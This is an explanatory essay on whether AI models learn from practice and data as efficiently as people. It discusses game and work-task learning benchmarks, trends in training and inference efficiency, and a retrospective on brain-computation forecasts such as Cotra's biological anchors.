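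In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported almost no sign of learning over 30 playthroughs. The scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat, far below an expert human's 20 out of 21. Newer models scored somewhat higher than older ones, but only because they started higher.

The models made basic mistakes. Threats in the game cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's 24-card deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The expert lost 0.6 cards a round this way and could play about 15 rounds a day. Random play lost 3.5 cards a round and lasted about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and lasted fewer than eight rounds, so they had much less time than the expert to pursue objectives.

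They also explored very little. There are 32 broad types of deck, and the best decks might score twice as much as the worst, but every model used a single type in at least half of its practice games. Gemini 3.1 Pro once ended four playthroughs as fast as it could to get to the ones that counted. A strategy guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

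Epoch AI then tested 15 people from its researchers' personal and professional networks between mid-July and mid-August. They played through a similar text interface for $30 an hour, with bonuses of 25% for reaching 10 objectives and 50% for reaching 15. Two dropped out. The remaining 13 had varying experience of the game, and one scored a perfect 21.

GPT-6 Astra soon beat the median human on average. It did so by using a single card to avoid much of the trouble with fatigue and travel, which gave it a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's page for Benjamin Ou, one of the benchmark's researchers. Earlier models had used the card without exploiting its potential. Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September and explained the change in an October report.

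The ban makes sense for a test of general learning, since one trick can hide other weaknesses. But good learners also find winning tricks, and the top human player had used the banned card. The human scores predate the ban, so models are now compared with people who were allowed to use the card.

To separate learning from initial skill, Epoch AI compares a model's score after practice with its score in a separate run of only two playthroughs, where it has to do well from the start. People can't forget the game and start again, so for them it compares the last two playthroughs with the first two. This could overstate human learning because the players knew that the early games would not count, although Epoch AI saw nobody deliberately waste them. But players who already knew the game had less to learn, which would make people's average improvement look smaller.

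The models have since started to learn from practice. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives from the extra playthroughs in one experimental setting, and other leading models were gaining two or three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

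The human data is limited to 13 people from one social circle. The evidence that the models have improved is stronger, because the same test showed no learning in July and shows it now. The test may even understate what the models can do. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch AI, praised the game but thought the arrangements for notes and summaries held the models back.

### Learning speed over a working day

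*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance Seed, the AI research division of the company behind TikTok, measures learning on tasks closer to real work. The benchmark's 134 tasks range from groundwater modelling and chip design to machine-checked proofs and computer games, and an agent works on each for at least 12 hours. The agent can test its work and submit versions to a separate judge, which checks them against hidden cases and returns a score or a diagnosis. For tasks where ByteDance recorded how long experts needed, the average was 57 hours.

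Any one agent's score on a single task moves in jumps and plateaus. The accompanying paper, *EdgeBench* (2026), averages the best score so far over all the tasks and finds that it follows a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid ÷ t)^β)

Here *t* is the time spent, *S_max* is the highest score the agent would ever reach, *t_mid* is the time it takes to reach half that score, and *β* sets how steeply the score rises. If *t_mid* is three hours and *β* is 1, an agent has half of its eventual score after three hours, two thirds after six and 80% after twelve.

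ByteDance's explanation is that a task consists of many small achievements, each of which makes related ones easier. Let *x* be the share achieved so far. Progress then depends on how much there is to build on, *x*, and how much remains, 1 − *x*. If the difficulty an agent has reached grows with the logarithm of time, then

dx ÷ d(ln t) = β × x × (1 − x)

Solving this gives x ÷ (1 − x) = (t ÷ t_mid)^β, which rearranges into the curve above.

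The very close fit is weak evidence for this explanation, because three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with average errors of about 0.40 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.39 for this one. The curve tracks the best score so far, so it can never fall, and averaging 134 such curves would smooth out most irregularities whatever the cause. One continuous run did better than several independent restarts, which is better evidence that agents learn, because it means they were using their experience and not just getting more attempts.

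The most important claim for forecasting is that learning speed doubles about every three months. ByteDance chose 18 tasks on which different models began with similar scores, to avoid crediting a model for what it already knew. It measured how much each model improved in two hours. The models came out between September 2025 and May 2026, a period that covers fewer than three doublings.

This measures learning per hour rather than per attempt, so it is not quite sample efficiency. In one 12-hour run, GPT-5.5 raised its score on reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal from 42.8 to 67.0. It submitted 224 versions, far more than a scientist would, and only 27 improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. A newer model that produced text twice as fast could fit more attempts into two hours and appear to learn faster, even if it learned no more from each one. ByteDance also did not test people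 on the tasks under the same conditions, so its measure can show that AI is learning faster, but not how close it is to a person.

### What the models brought, and what they keep

Astra needs about as little practice as a person on the ARC games. This comparison leaves out the trillions of tokens it trained on first. Chollet's formula would ignore most of that text, because few web pages help with an unnamed game on a coloured grid. But Astra's general ability to learn quickly also came from that training, and models trained on only about as many words as a child encounters don't reliably develop it. Nobody has yet built a system that learns new tasks as fast as a person without first giving it far more data than a person gets.

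The tests also favour learning from quick, clear feedback. In a game, the rules stay fixed, each move has a visible result, and the player finds out within minutes whether a plan worked. Someone learning to manage a team may wait months to find out, and may never be sure which decision was responsible. EdgeBench includes slower and messier tasks, but its agents still get a judge's verdict many times a day. The ARC games are over in one sitting, and even ten rounds of Earthborne Rangers take perhaps 20 to 40 hours of human play. Parity on these tasks is good evidence that AI could quickly learn unfamiliar software, but weaker evidence that it could learn a profession.

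People also keep what they learn. Solving a game doesn't change Astra's parameters, and a new session starts without any memory of the game unless the software supplies notes. A company can copy notes to thousands of agents at once, but each agent has to find and reread them every time, and they contain only what an agent thought to write down. When Generality Labs examined the July models' notes on Earthborne Rangers, it found contradictions that the agents never corrected, and anecdotes instead of long-term strategy.

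Agents can also get worse at old tasks even when the model has not changed. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* gave agents a growing collection of tools, written skills and specialist helpers, and some then failed tasks they had already solved. The largest loss on the benchmark's retention measure was 34.7%. Letting agents save what they had learned for later stages helped inconsistently. People may work slowly for a week after their company buys new software, but they rarely forget how to do the rest of their job.

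## How fast is AI learning becoming more efficient?

A forecaster who treats parity with humans as a threshold needs to know how fast AI training is becoming more efficient. Researchers usually fix a level of performance and calculate how much computation each year's best method needs to reach it. They call the improvement algorithmic efficiency, although better algorithms explain only part of it.

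### Holding the target still

The best-known early measurement used image recognition. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a major contest in classifying photographs. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, later took six leading image models from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet's accuracy. The best 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes their paper's finding that software for a standard set of scheduling-type problems halved its running time about every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware.

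Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or a little under threefold a year. A training run that needed 1,000 chips one year would need about 350 the next.

Ho's group fitted a curve relating computation, performance and date to data on hundreds of published models, rather than retraining old ones. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho acknowledges this method's weaknesses. The curve falsely assumes that every company's methods are equally good at any given time, and the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. A simpler approach is to pick a benchmark score and draw a line through the models that reached it with less and less computation. Those lines are often based on only a few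 models, and one implied a 30,000-fold improvement per year.

The uncertainty ranges in published studies span 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates four- to eightfold for Meta's first two Llama families, with intervals that extend down to no improvement. Ho's best guess, which covers the later stages of training as well as pretraining, is about tenfold a year, and he gives an 80% chance that the rate is between 2 and 50. Most of the evidence points to a fast rate, but it is hardly precise enough to support a forecast that depends on the difference between threefold and tenfold.

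### Gains that depend on the size of the run

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. If an old method needs computation *C* to reach some level of performance and a new one needs only *C* ÷ *f* to reach the same level, the new method's gain is *f*. Gundlach and colleagues allowed *f* to change with *C*, whereas earlier studies treated it as a single number.

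Researchers trained small Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and removed recent improvements one at a time. Most improvements cut the computation needed for training by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older design, the improvements cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding generous estimates for improvements the researchers could not test, such as better training text, brought the total to about 76.

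The rest of the gain seems to come from scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about eightfold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extend that trend to the amount of computation developers were using in 2023 and estimate that the Transformer contributed a factor of 352. A 2022 correction to how developers split computation between model size and training text contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6, which multiply to about 3,400. On this account, two ideas produced most of a decade's measured progress, and they became more valuable as companies spent more on computation.

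Steven Byrnes illustrates the confusion this causes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). In his example, everyone adopted Transformers in 2018, nobody invented anything afterwards, and the Transformer's lead over the LSTM was ten times larger at 2025's scale than at 2018's. The usual method would record an extra tenfold algorithmic improvement over those seven years, even though the algorithms never changed. The choice of baseline has a similar effect. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a series of increasingly large models using a design called mixture of experts improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers, because its advantage over those stays at about twofold.

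The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the 2023 figures lie several orders of magnitude beyond anything the group trained. Ho also thinks it leaves too much unexplained, because capabilities improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training computation. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 for training a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed score. METR warned that the contest's history omits failed ideas, and that what helps a model of that size may not matter for one a thousand times larger.

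Small training runs matter most for parity. On Nvidia's B200 chips, the 17.5 MWh of food energy a person needs over twenty years would power roughly 5 × 10^22 FLOP of training, after accounting for the data centre's other equipment. That is about a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. If efficiency gains are smaller for smaller runs, a trend measured at Grok 4's scale will overstate how quickly training energy can fall to a person's level.

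### Better text or a better learner?

In 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better training text is the main cause of the measured efficiency gains. Companies used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter those pages heavily, pay experts to write examples, and use large models to write text for smaller ones.

Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a published recipe for building a model and a public text dataset, then trained models using different combinations of the two. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, for which a trained classifier picks out the useful parts of the whole web. They scored the models on ten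 fairly easy benchmarks.

Over the six years, newer training text cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it only about 15-fold, not the 44-fold that multiplying the two would give. That is a 1.57-fold improvement a year, about half of Ho's annual rate. Patel's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, so they would miss any gains that appear only at larger scales. Small models also probably benefit more from careful filtering, since they have less capacity to spare for low-quality text. Patel also points out that much research on models has gone into making very large runs possible, which this kind of test doesn't measure.

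The result matters for sample efficiency because better training text does not make a model better at learning. If most of the improvement came from the text, today's models learn only a little more from the same page than 2019 models did.

### Four trends that people confuse

In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spent about $73 training a model that beat GPT-2's benchmark score. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quotes his estimate that OpenAI spent $43,000 training the original in 2019. The cost therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Byrnes roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to fitting the software to the chips more closely, and 8 to better data. The split is guesswork, but it shows that a fall in price can combine several kinds of progress. On his estimate, better algorithms and data together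 account for a 40-fold improvement, or about 1.7-fold a year, the same rate that Hernandez and Brown found for images.

The price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen much faster. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarizes an Epoch AI report that puts the decline at 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year, over the past three years. That is four times as fast as the decline for DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as for lithium batteries. Prices reflect competition, profit margins and cheaper chips as well as technical progress. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year. They tried to isolate the technical part by looking only at models that anyone can download and run, where margins should be thin, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices, which left a decline of about threefold a year.

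Byrnes attributes most of that threefold to distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the large model's ability with 3% of the training computation. Distillation makes answers cheaper because a small model produces them, but someone still had to train the large model first, on all of its data. A sharp fall in prices is therefore not evidence that AI is getting closer to learning with as little energy and data as a person.

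Chips improve more slowly than either. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that operations per joule double about every two years. Gains in daily use may be larger, because faster memory access lets a chip do more work with the same arithmetic capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power behind it grew 2.6-fold.

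| What falls or rises at fixed performance | Recent rate per year | Kind of parity it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Computation needed for training | About 3-fold, with a very wide range | Training energy, once combined with chip efficiency |
| Price of running a model | 5- to 13-fold | Running energy, loosely |
| Chip operations per joule | 1.4-fold | Training energy and running energy |
| Data needed for training | No agreed figure | Lifetime data |

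None of the four measures practice on a new task, which depends on what a model can do after training.

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring running energy directly. It reports the power that AI chips drew while models small enough for a personal computer answered about a million real questions. Correct answers per joule rose 18-fold between the best pairing of model and chip from 2023 and the best from 2025. The chips contributed a factor of 5.9 and the models 3.1. The share of questions answered correctly also rose about 3.1-fold, from 23% to 71%, so the energy used per question fell only about sixfold. The 18-fold figure understates the progress in one respect, because no amount of extra electricity would have let the 2023 model answer most of the questions it got wrong.

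### Has AI become better at learning from little data?

Patel wrote in June that AI training had perhaps become little more sample-efficient, and that developers had mostly broadened and improved the data. His experiment three months later fits that view, which is probably right about what companies do. They have had plenty of text and limited computation, and they often train a model on far more text than its size calls for, because a small model is cheaper to run. Part of the gap between how much data models and people learn from is therefore a business decision.

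Research on training with scarce text points the other way. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) limits the training text to 200 million tokens but sets no limit on computation. Models much larger than usual, trained on the same text many times, began to memorize it and got worse at predicting new text. To prevent this, Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which keeps parameters small, at up to 30 times the standard strength. Performance then kept improving with model size. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped even more, apparently because each model learns different patterns.

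Taking both steps to the limit would match ordinary training on an estimated 5.17 times as much text. Part of the gain does not require an unwieldy model, since a single small model trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of the benefit of combining them. On mathematical text, a group of models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens outperformed a standard model trained on all 73 billion.

A public contest, *NanoGPT Slowrun*, has since gone further. It gives entrants 100 million tokens of web text, about as many words as a child hears by age eleven, and sets no limit on time or computation. *NanoGPT Slowrun* (Q Labs, 2026) reported in March 2026 that a group of 1.8-billion-parameter models, 18 billion parameters in all, had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. This tenfold saving in data took a few weeks of work.

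Given these results, the claim that data efficiency has barely improved looks too strong. Researchers who tried to reduce the data needed soon cut it five- to tenfold, though so far only on small datasets and mostly as measured by how well models predict text. But their methods use much more computation, so they can easily move AI further from parity with humans in energy while moving it closer in data. One pass through 100 million tokens with an 18-billion-parameter model takes about 36 times as much arithmetic as ordinary training on a billion tokens with a model of the usual size for that much text, and these methods make many passes.

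Companies may soon have to accept that trade. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the amount of text on the web grows by 3%, while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold.

### Working out the dates

If the AI's requirement is *gap* times the human one and falls by a constant factor each year, the number of years until they are equal is

t = ln(gap) ÷ ln(annual factor)

For a gap of 100,000 and a threefold improvement each year, that is 11.5 ÷ 1.10, or about 10.5 years.

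Training energy is the number of operations divided by the operations per joule, so it falls as training needs less computation and as chips become more efficient. If the computation needed falls threefold a year and chips become 1.4 times as efficient, training energy falls 4.2-fold a year. A slow case keeps the same chip improvement but uses Byrnes's estimate that core learning algorithms have improved by about 30% a year since 2018, which gives a 1.8-fold annual fall. A fast case combines Ho's tenfold annual reduction in computation with a projection by the chipmaker AMD, reported by DataCenterNews, that the same energy will power 20 times as much computation in 2030 as in 2024. That projection implies a 1.65-fold improvement each year, so training energy falls 16.5-fold a year. The starting point is Grok 4's training energy of 310 GWh in July 2025.

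| Energy counted for the person over 20 years | Gap | Slow (1.8 a year) | Middle (4.2 a year) | Fast (16.5 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An American's full energy use | 180 | 2034 | 2029 | 2027 |
| The body | 18,000 | 2041 | 2032 | 2029 |
| The brain | 89,000 | 2044 | 2033 | 2029 |

These are the years when somebody could train a model as good as Grok 4 with the energy a person uses. Grok 4 is better than most people at some things and much worse at others, so parity at equal skill would come later. If matching a person took 100 times as much computation as training Grok 4, the middle dates would be a little over three years later.

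Running an AI on ordinary chatbot questions often already takes less energy than a person would use. On the ARC games, Astra may have used about a thousand times as much energy as a human player. The 18-fold efficiency gain reported by Saad-Falcon and colleagues works out to four- to ninefold a year, because the paper gives the span as both two years and 16 months. At those rates, a thousandfold gap would close in three to five years.

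Progress in data efficiency is harder to estimate because there is no accepted trend to extend. The threefold fall in computation overstates the fall in data needed. Efficient developers scale parameters and tokens together, and computation is proportional to the product of the two, so it grows with the square of the data. A method that needs a third of the computation therefore needs about 1/√3 as much text, a 1.7-fold improvement.

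| Assumed fall in data needs | Factor per year | Years to close a gap of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | 1 | Never |
| Only the better recipes in Patel's experiment (1.24-fold in computation) | 1.11 | 107 |
| Threefold less computation, converted to data | 1.7 | 21 |
| Threefold less data | 3 | 10.5 |
| The Slowrun's tenfold saving, repeated every year | 10 | 5 |

The last row is an upper bound, since nobody has shown that a one-off trick can be repeated every year, or that it works on trillions of tokens. The date of parity depends only weakly on the size of the gap. At threefold improvement a year, a gap of 3,700 (GPT-3 against an average twenty-year-old) closes in 7.5 years and a gap of a million in 12.6. The time to parity is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the yearly improvement factor, so when the yearly improvement is small, a slight change in it can move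 the date by decades.

### Why the dates are fragile

The dates are for a fixed level of capability, but companies use efficiency gains to train more capable models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost 3.5-fold. If the power used in training kept doubling every year until 2032, when the middle estimate has a Grok 4 equivalent training on the energy in one person's food, the leading model would draw about 100 times as much power in training as Grok 4 did. AI could therefore reach parity in training energy at Grok 4's level of capability while the energy use of leading models was further from a person's than ever.

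Running costs show the same pattern. The price of reaching a given score fell, but Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available models rose three- to 18-fold a year as the models grew and reasoned for longer.

The rate of improvement also depends on how hard the target is. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell 1.7-fold. The first systems with a new ability are expensive and inefficient, and a lot of the early savings come from fixing those inefficiencies. Extrapolating from the frontier therefore overestimates later gains, because a frontier target becomes an easy one within a couple of years. Extrapolating from an easy target can underestimate progress. An influential 2020 forecast went wrong partly because it relied on the AlexNet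 figure, which came from an easy target.

Some sources of improvement will run out. Chips have saved energy by using less precise numbers, but precision can't go below 1 bit. If each halving of the bits doubled the operations per joule, going from 4 bits to 1 would give a fourfold gain, equal to about four years of the current trend. Byrnes argues that tuning software to particular chips will also run out, since no program can use more than 100% of a chip. The physical limit is further off. For the way chips multiply today, Landauer's principle allows about 250,000 times as many operations per joule as a B200 manages, which would take 37 years to reach at 40% improvement a year. Engineering problems such as the energy needed to move data will probably slow progress long before then.

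Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* suggests that a model below some number of parameters cannot be a good general agent, however well it is distilled, and that benchmarks overstate how well distilled models work in practice.

The amount of training data needed to reach a fixed level of performance also has a lower limit, because a learner cannot know facts it has never encountered, and the words a person hears by age twenty do not contain all the facts that Llama 3.1 can reproduce. If that level of performance includes broad knowledge, the amount of data needed must stop falling before it matches what a person hears in childhood. It could fall that far only for skills that a childhood's worth of language is enough to teach.

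Progress might also jump. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that AI will remain much less sample-efficient than people until AI systems do most AI research themselves, and that the gap will then close quickly because those systems would search for a better learning algorithm. It also suggests that parity could be delayed, because developers have improved their data by collecting the best that human experts can produce, and once they have done that they will have to create better data from scratch. Both arguments are speculative, and extrapolating a smooth curve from the past few years accounts for neither a jump nor a delay.

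## How have forecasts based on the brain's budget turned out?

For about fifty years, forecasters have estimated some measure of the brain's computation, worked out when computers would match it, and offered that year as a date for human-level AI. Several of those years have passed. Early forecasts used the brain's computing speed, and later ones used the total computation the brain performs while a person grows up.

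### A computer as fast as a brain

Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose retina calculation Carlsmith later used, started forecasting because his laboratory's mainframe in the early 1970s was far too slow for even simple vision in real time (Moravec 2004, *Robot Predictions Evolution*). His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field only needed some theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec estimated that a brain did about 10^12 operations a second, a million times more than AI researchers' machines. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a fast enough computer in about ten years.

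Nobody launched one, so Moravec turned to the falling price of computing. For his book *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated the brain's computing speed at 10^13 operations a second by scaling up from the retina by number of neurons. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and $10,000 machines to reach it by 2020 or 2030. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 10^14 operations a second.

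Moravec's dates for AI itself moved further than his dates for hardware. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that in 1988 he predicted AGI for 2010, and in 1999 for 2040. In *Rise of the Robots*, written around 1999, he predicted that robots would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, but in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) he expected cheap machines to have the necessary hardware in the 2020s.

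The forecast hardware arrived on time or early. Several supercomputers could do more than 10^13 operations a second by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech reached that speed by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. In 2017, Nvidia's V100 was ten times as fast and cost about $10,000. Human-level AI did not follow, because nobody had a program that could make these machines do what a brain does.

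The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure for the brain. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), put it at 10^16 calculations a second and predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023. In that year, a $1,600 graphics card did about 8 × 10^13 calculations a second, so $1,000 bought about 1/200 of what he predicted.

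In 2001 Kurzweil had allowed about a decade for software to catch up with the hardware, and the book predicts that a machine will pass a Turing test by 2029. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people in five-minute conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a persona. Kurzweil had a longer and tougher interview in mind, but this forecast looks much better than his forecast of hardware prices, which suggests that it depended little on the brain's computing speed.

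Kurzweil also predicted that the "Singularity", after which he expected machine intelligence to dwarf human intelligence, would come in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation. If $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations a second in the early 2030s and the world spends $10^12 a year on computing, it adds capacity for at least 10^26 calculations a second each year, which is his estimate for all living human brains. He projected that $1,000 would buy that much by the mid-2040s. The calculation doesn't cover what the computing would be used for.

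### Adding the cost of learning

A computer as fast as a brain still has to be trained, which takes far more computation than running the trained model. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could afford it. She used six "biological anchors", each a different guess at the computation required.

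The lifetime anchor is the closest to parity with a human learner. Cotra took about a billion seconds, or 32 years, as the time from infancy to peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

She thought this was far too low for a machine and raised it a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily", to a median of 10^27, partly because AI systems already needed much more experience than people. By her count, GPT-3 had read for about 100 human lifetimes and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, had played for 10,000. Babies also start with priors from evolution. Her colleague Paul Christiano had found that technologies typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts, but only 10 to 1,000 times as much to run. Training a model is more like making something than running it, and Grok 4's training energy, 89,000 times what a brain uses in twenty years, is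 inside Christiano's range for making things.

Cotra then took into account that nobody had yet trained a transformative model. Training AlphaStar had taken about 10^23 FLOP and $1 million, and companies would have spent far more if they had expected a transformative result. She therefore ruled out training requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median to 10^28.

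The evolution anchor counts the computation in every animal brain since the first neurons appeared. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, with 10^21 of them alive at a time and each doing 10^4 FLOP/s:

10^21 × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 s = 10^41 FLOP

She doubted that training would need this much. By this estimate, AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than a second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the earliest jellyfish.

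The three neural network anchors, which carry most of the weight, start from a model about ten times as computationally demanding as the brain. It performs 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra gave it about 3 × 10^14 parameters and multiplied:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × seconds per example × number of examples

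The number of examples grows with the number of parameters. The length of an example, which Cotra called the effective horizon, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. That could be about a second for predicting the next word, but years for running a company. Her short-horizon median of 32 seconds and 10^31 FLOP implies about 3 × 10^13 examples. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

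The genome anchor uses the same method but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with horizons of a year or more. Cotra noticed that this made the estimated cost of some abilities suspiciously low. Under this anchor, a model that could learn new video games as well as a person would have cost only about $2 million to train, yet researchers had tried and failed to build one.

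| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (minutes to days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (hours to years) | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

Later summaries differ from Cotra's report. For example, Epoch AI's 2022 guide gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%, and puts the short-horizon median at 10^32.

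### From FLOP to a date

To get a date, Cotra compared the computation needed with the computation somebody could buy. According to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 explainer on Astral Codex Ten, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years and the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025. She then expected spending to double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years.

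The medium-horizon anchor illustrates how these trends produce a forecast date. By 2025, a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26. Algorithms are four times as efficient, which lowers the requirement to 7.5 × 10^33 FLOP, about 19 million times what $1 billion buys. Cheaper chips, higher spending and better algorithms then shrink the gap about 2.5-fold a year, closing it in a little under 19 years, so transformative AI would become affordable in about 2044.

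Cotra repeated this with a full probability distribution for each anchor, and she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if all the anchors were too low. Epoch AI reports her probability of transformative AI as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

Her forecast of computation was accurate. Her trends imply 4 × 10^26 FLOP for 2025, which is within about 20% of the estimate for Grok 4, released that July.

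### What happened when AI used as much as a lifetime

Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of Cotra's unadjusted lifetime figure. Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24. It could explain jokes and, when prompted to reason step by step, solve more than half of a set of primary-school maths problems, but it also made up facts and could not complete long tasks. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP a year later and passed professional exams. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26, or 500 times Cotra's figure.

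Even allowing for uncertainty about the brain's computing power, a human lifetime of compute has not worked as a threshold for transformative AI. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s puts a lifetime at between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. AlphaStar's training compute passed the bottom of that range in 2019, and Grok 4's passed the top in 2025. The world economy still grows at about 3% a year, compared with the roughly 30% that Cotra set as the standard for transformative AI.

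As Cotra expected, transformative AI did not arrive when training runs matched a human lifetime of computation. But AI became useful to the general public around that time, when ChatGPT, which ran on a model of about PaLM's scale, appeared at the end of 2022. The timing may be a coincidence, since an estimate that spans four orders of magnitude is bound to be near some important event.

Cotra's adjusted figure of 10^28 FLOP assumed 2020 methods. If algorithms improved threefold a year, Grok 4's training computation was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with those methods, so it exceeded the adjusted figure too, by a factor of about 12. Her distribution had a long tail above the median, so this result does not rule out the lifetime anchor, but it makes the anchor less likely to be right than it seemed in 2020.

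### The forecast that came out too late

Few forecasters now expect human-level AI as late as the 2050s. Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. In a February 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten traced most of the error to one input. John Crox had compared the forecast with Epoch AI's measurements from 2020 to 2025:

| Growth per year | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
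| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| The two combined | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The combined measured rate is three times the forecast rate, and algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the difference on a logarithmic scale. Cotra started with the rate from the AlexNet study and lowered it, reasoning that researchers could optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative task. She acknowledged that her estimate was weak, writing that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

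The next table shows how much the growth rate matters. The middle column continues Cotra's trends from 2025, without her cap on spending. The last column starts from Grok 4 and assumes 10.7-fold growth a year.

| Anchor | Median reached on Cotra's trends | Median reached at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2027 | Before mid-2025 |
| Short horizon | 2035 | 2027 |
| Genome | 2041 | 2029 |
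| Medium horizon | 2044 | 2030 |
| Long horizon | After 2050 | 2034 |
| Evolution | After 2060 | 2037 |

At the faster rate, AI would reach anchors that span a factor of 10^13 within about thirteen years of one another. The choice of anchor, which took up much of the report and the argument about it, therefore matters much less than how fast AI approaches the anchors. Growth that fast could not last until 2037, however, because the size of the economy would limit spending.

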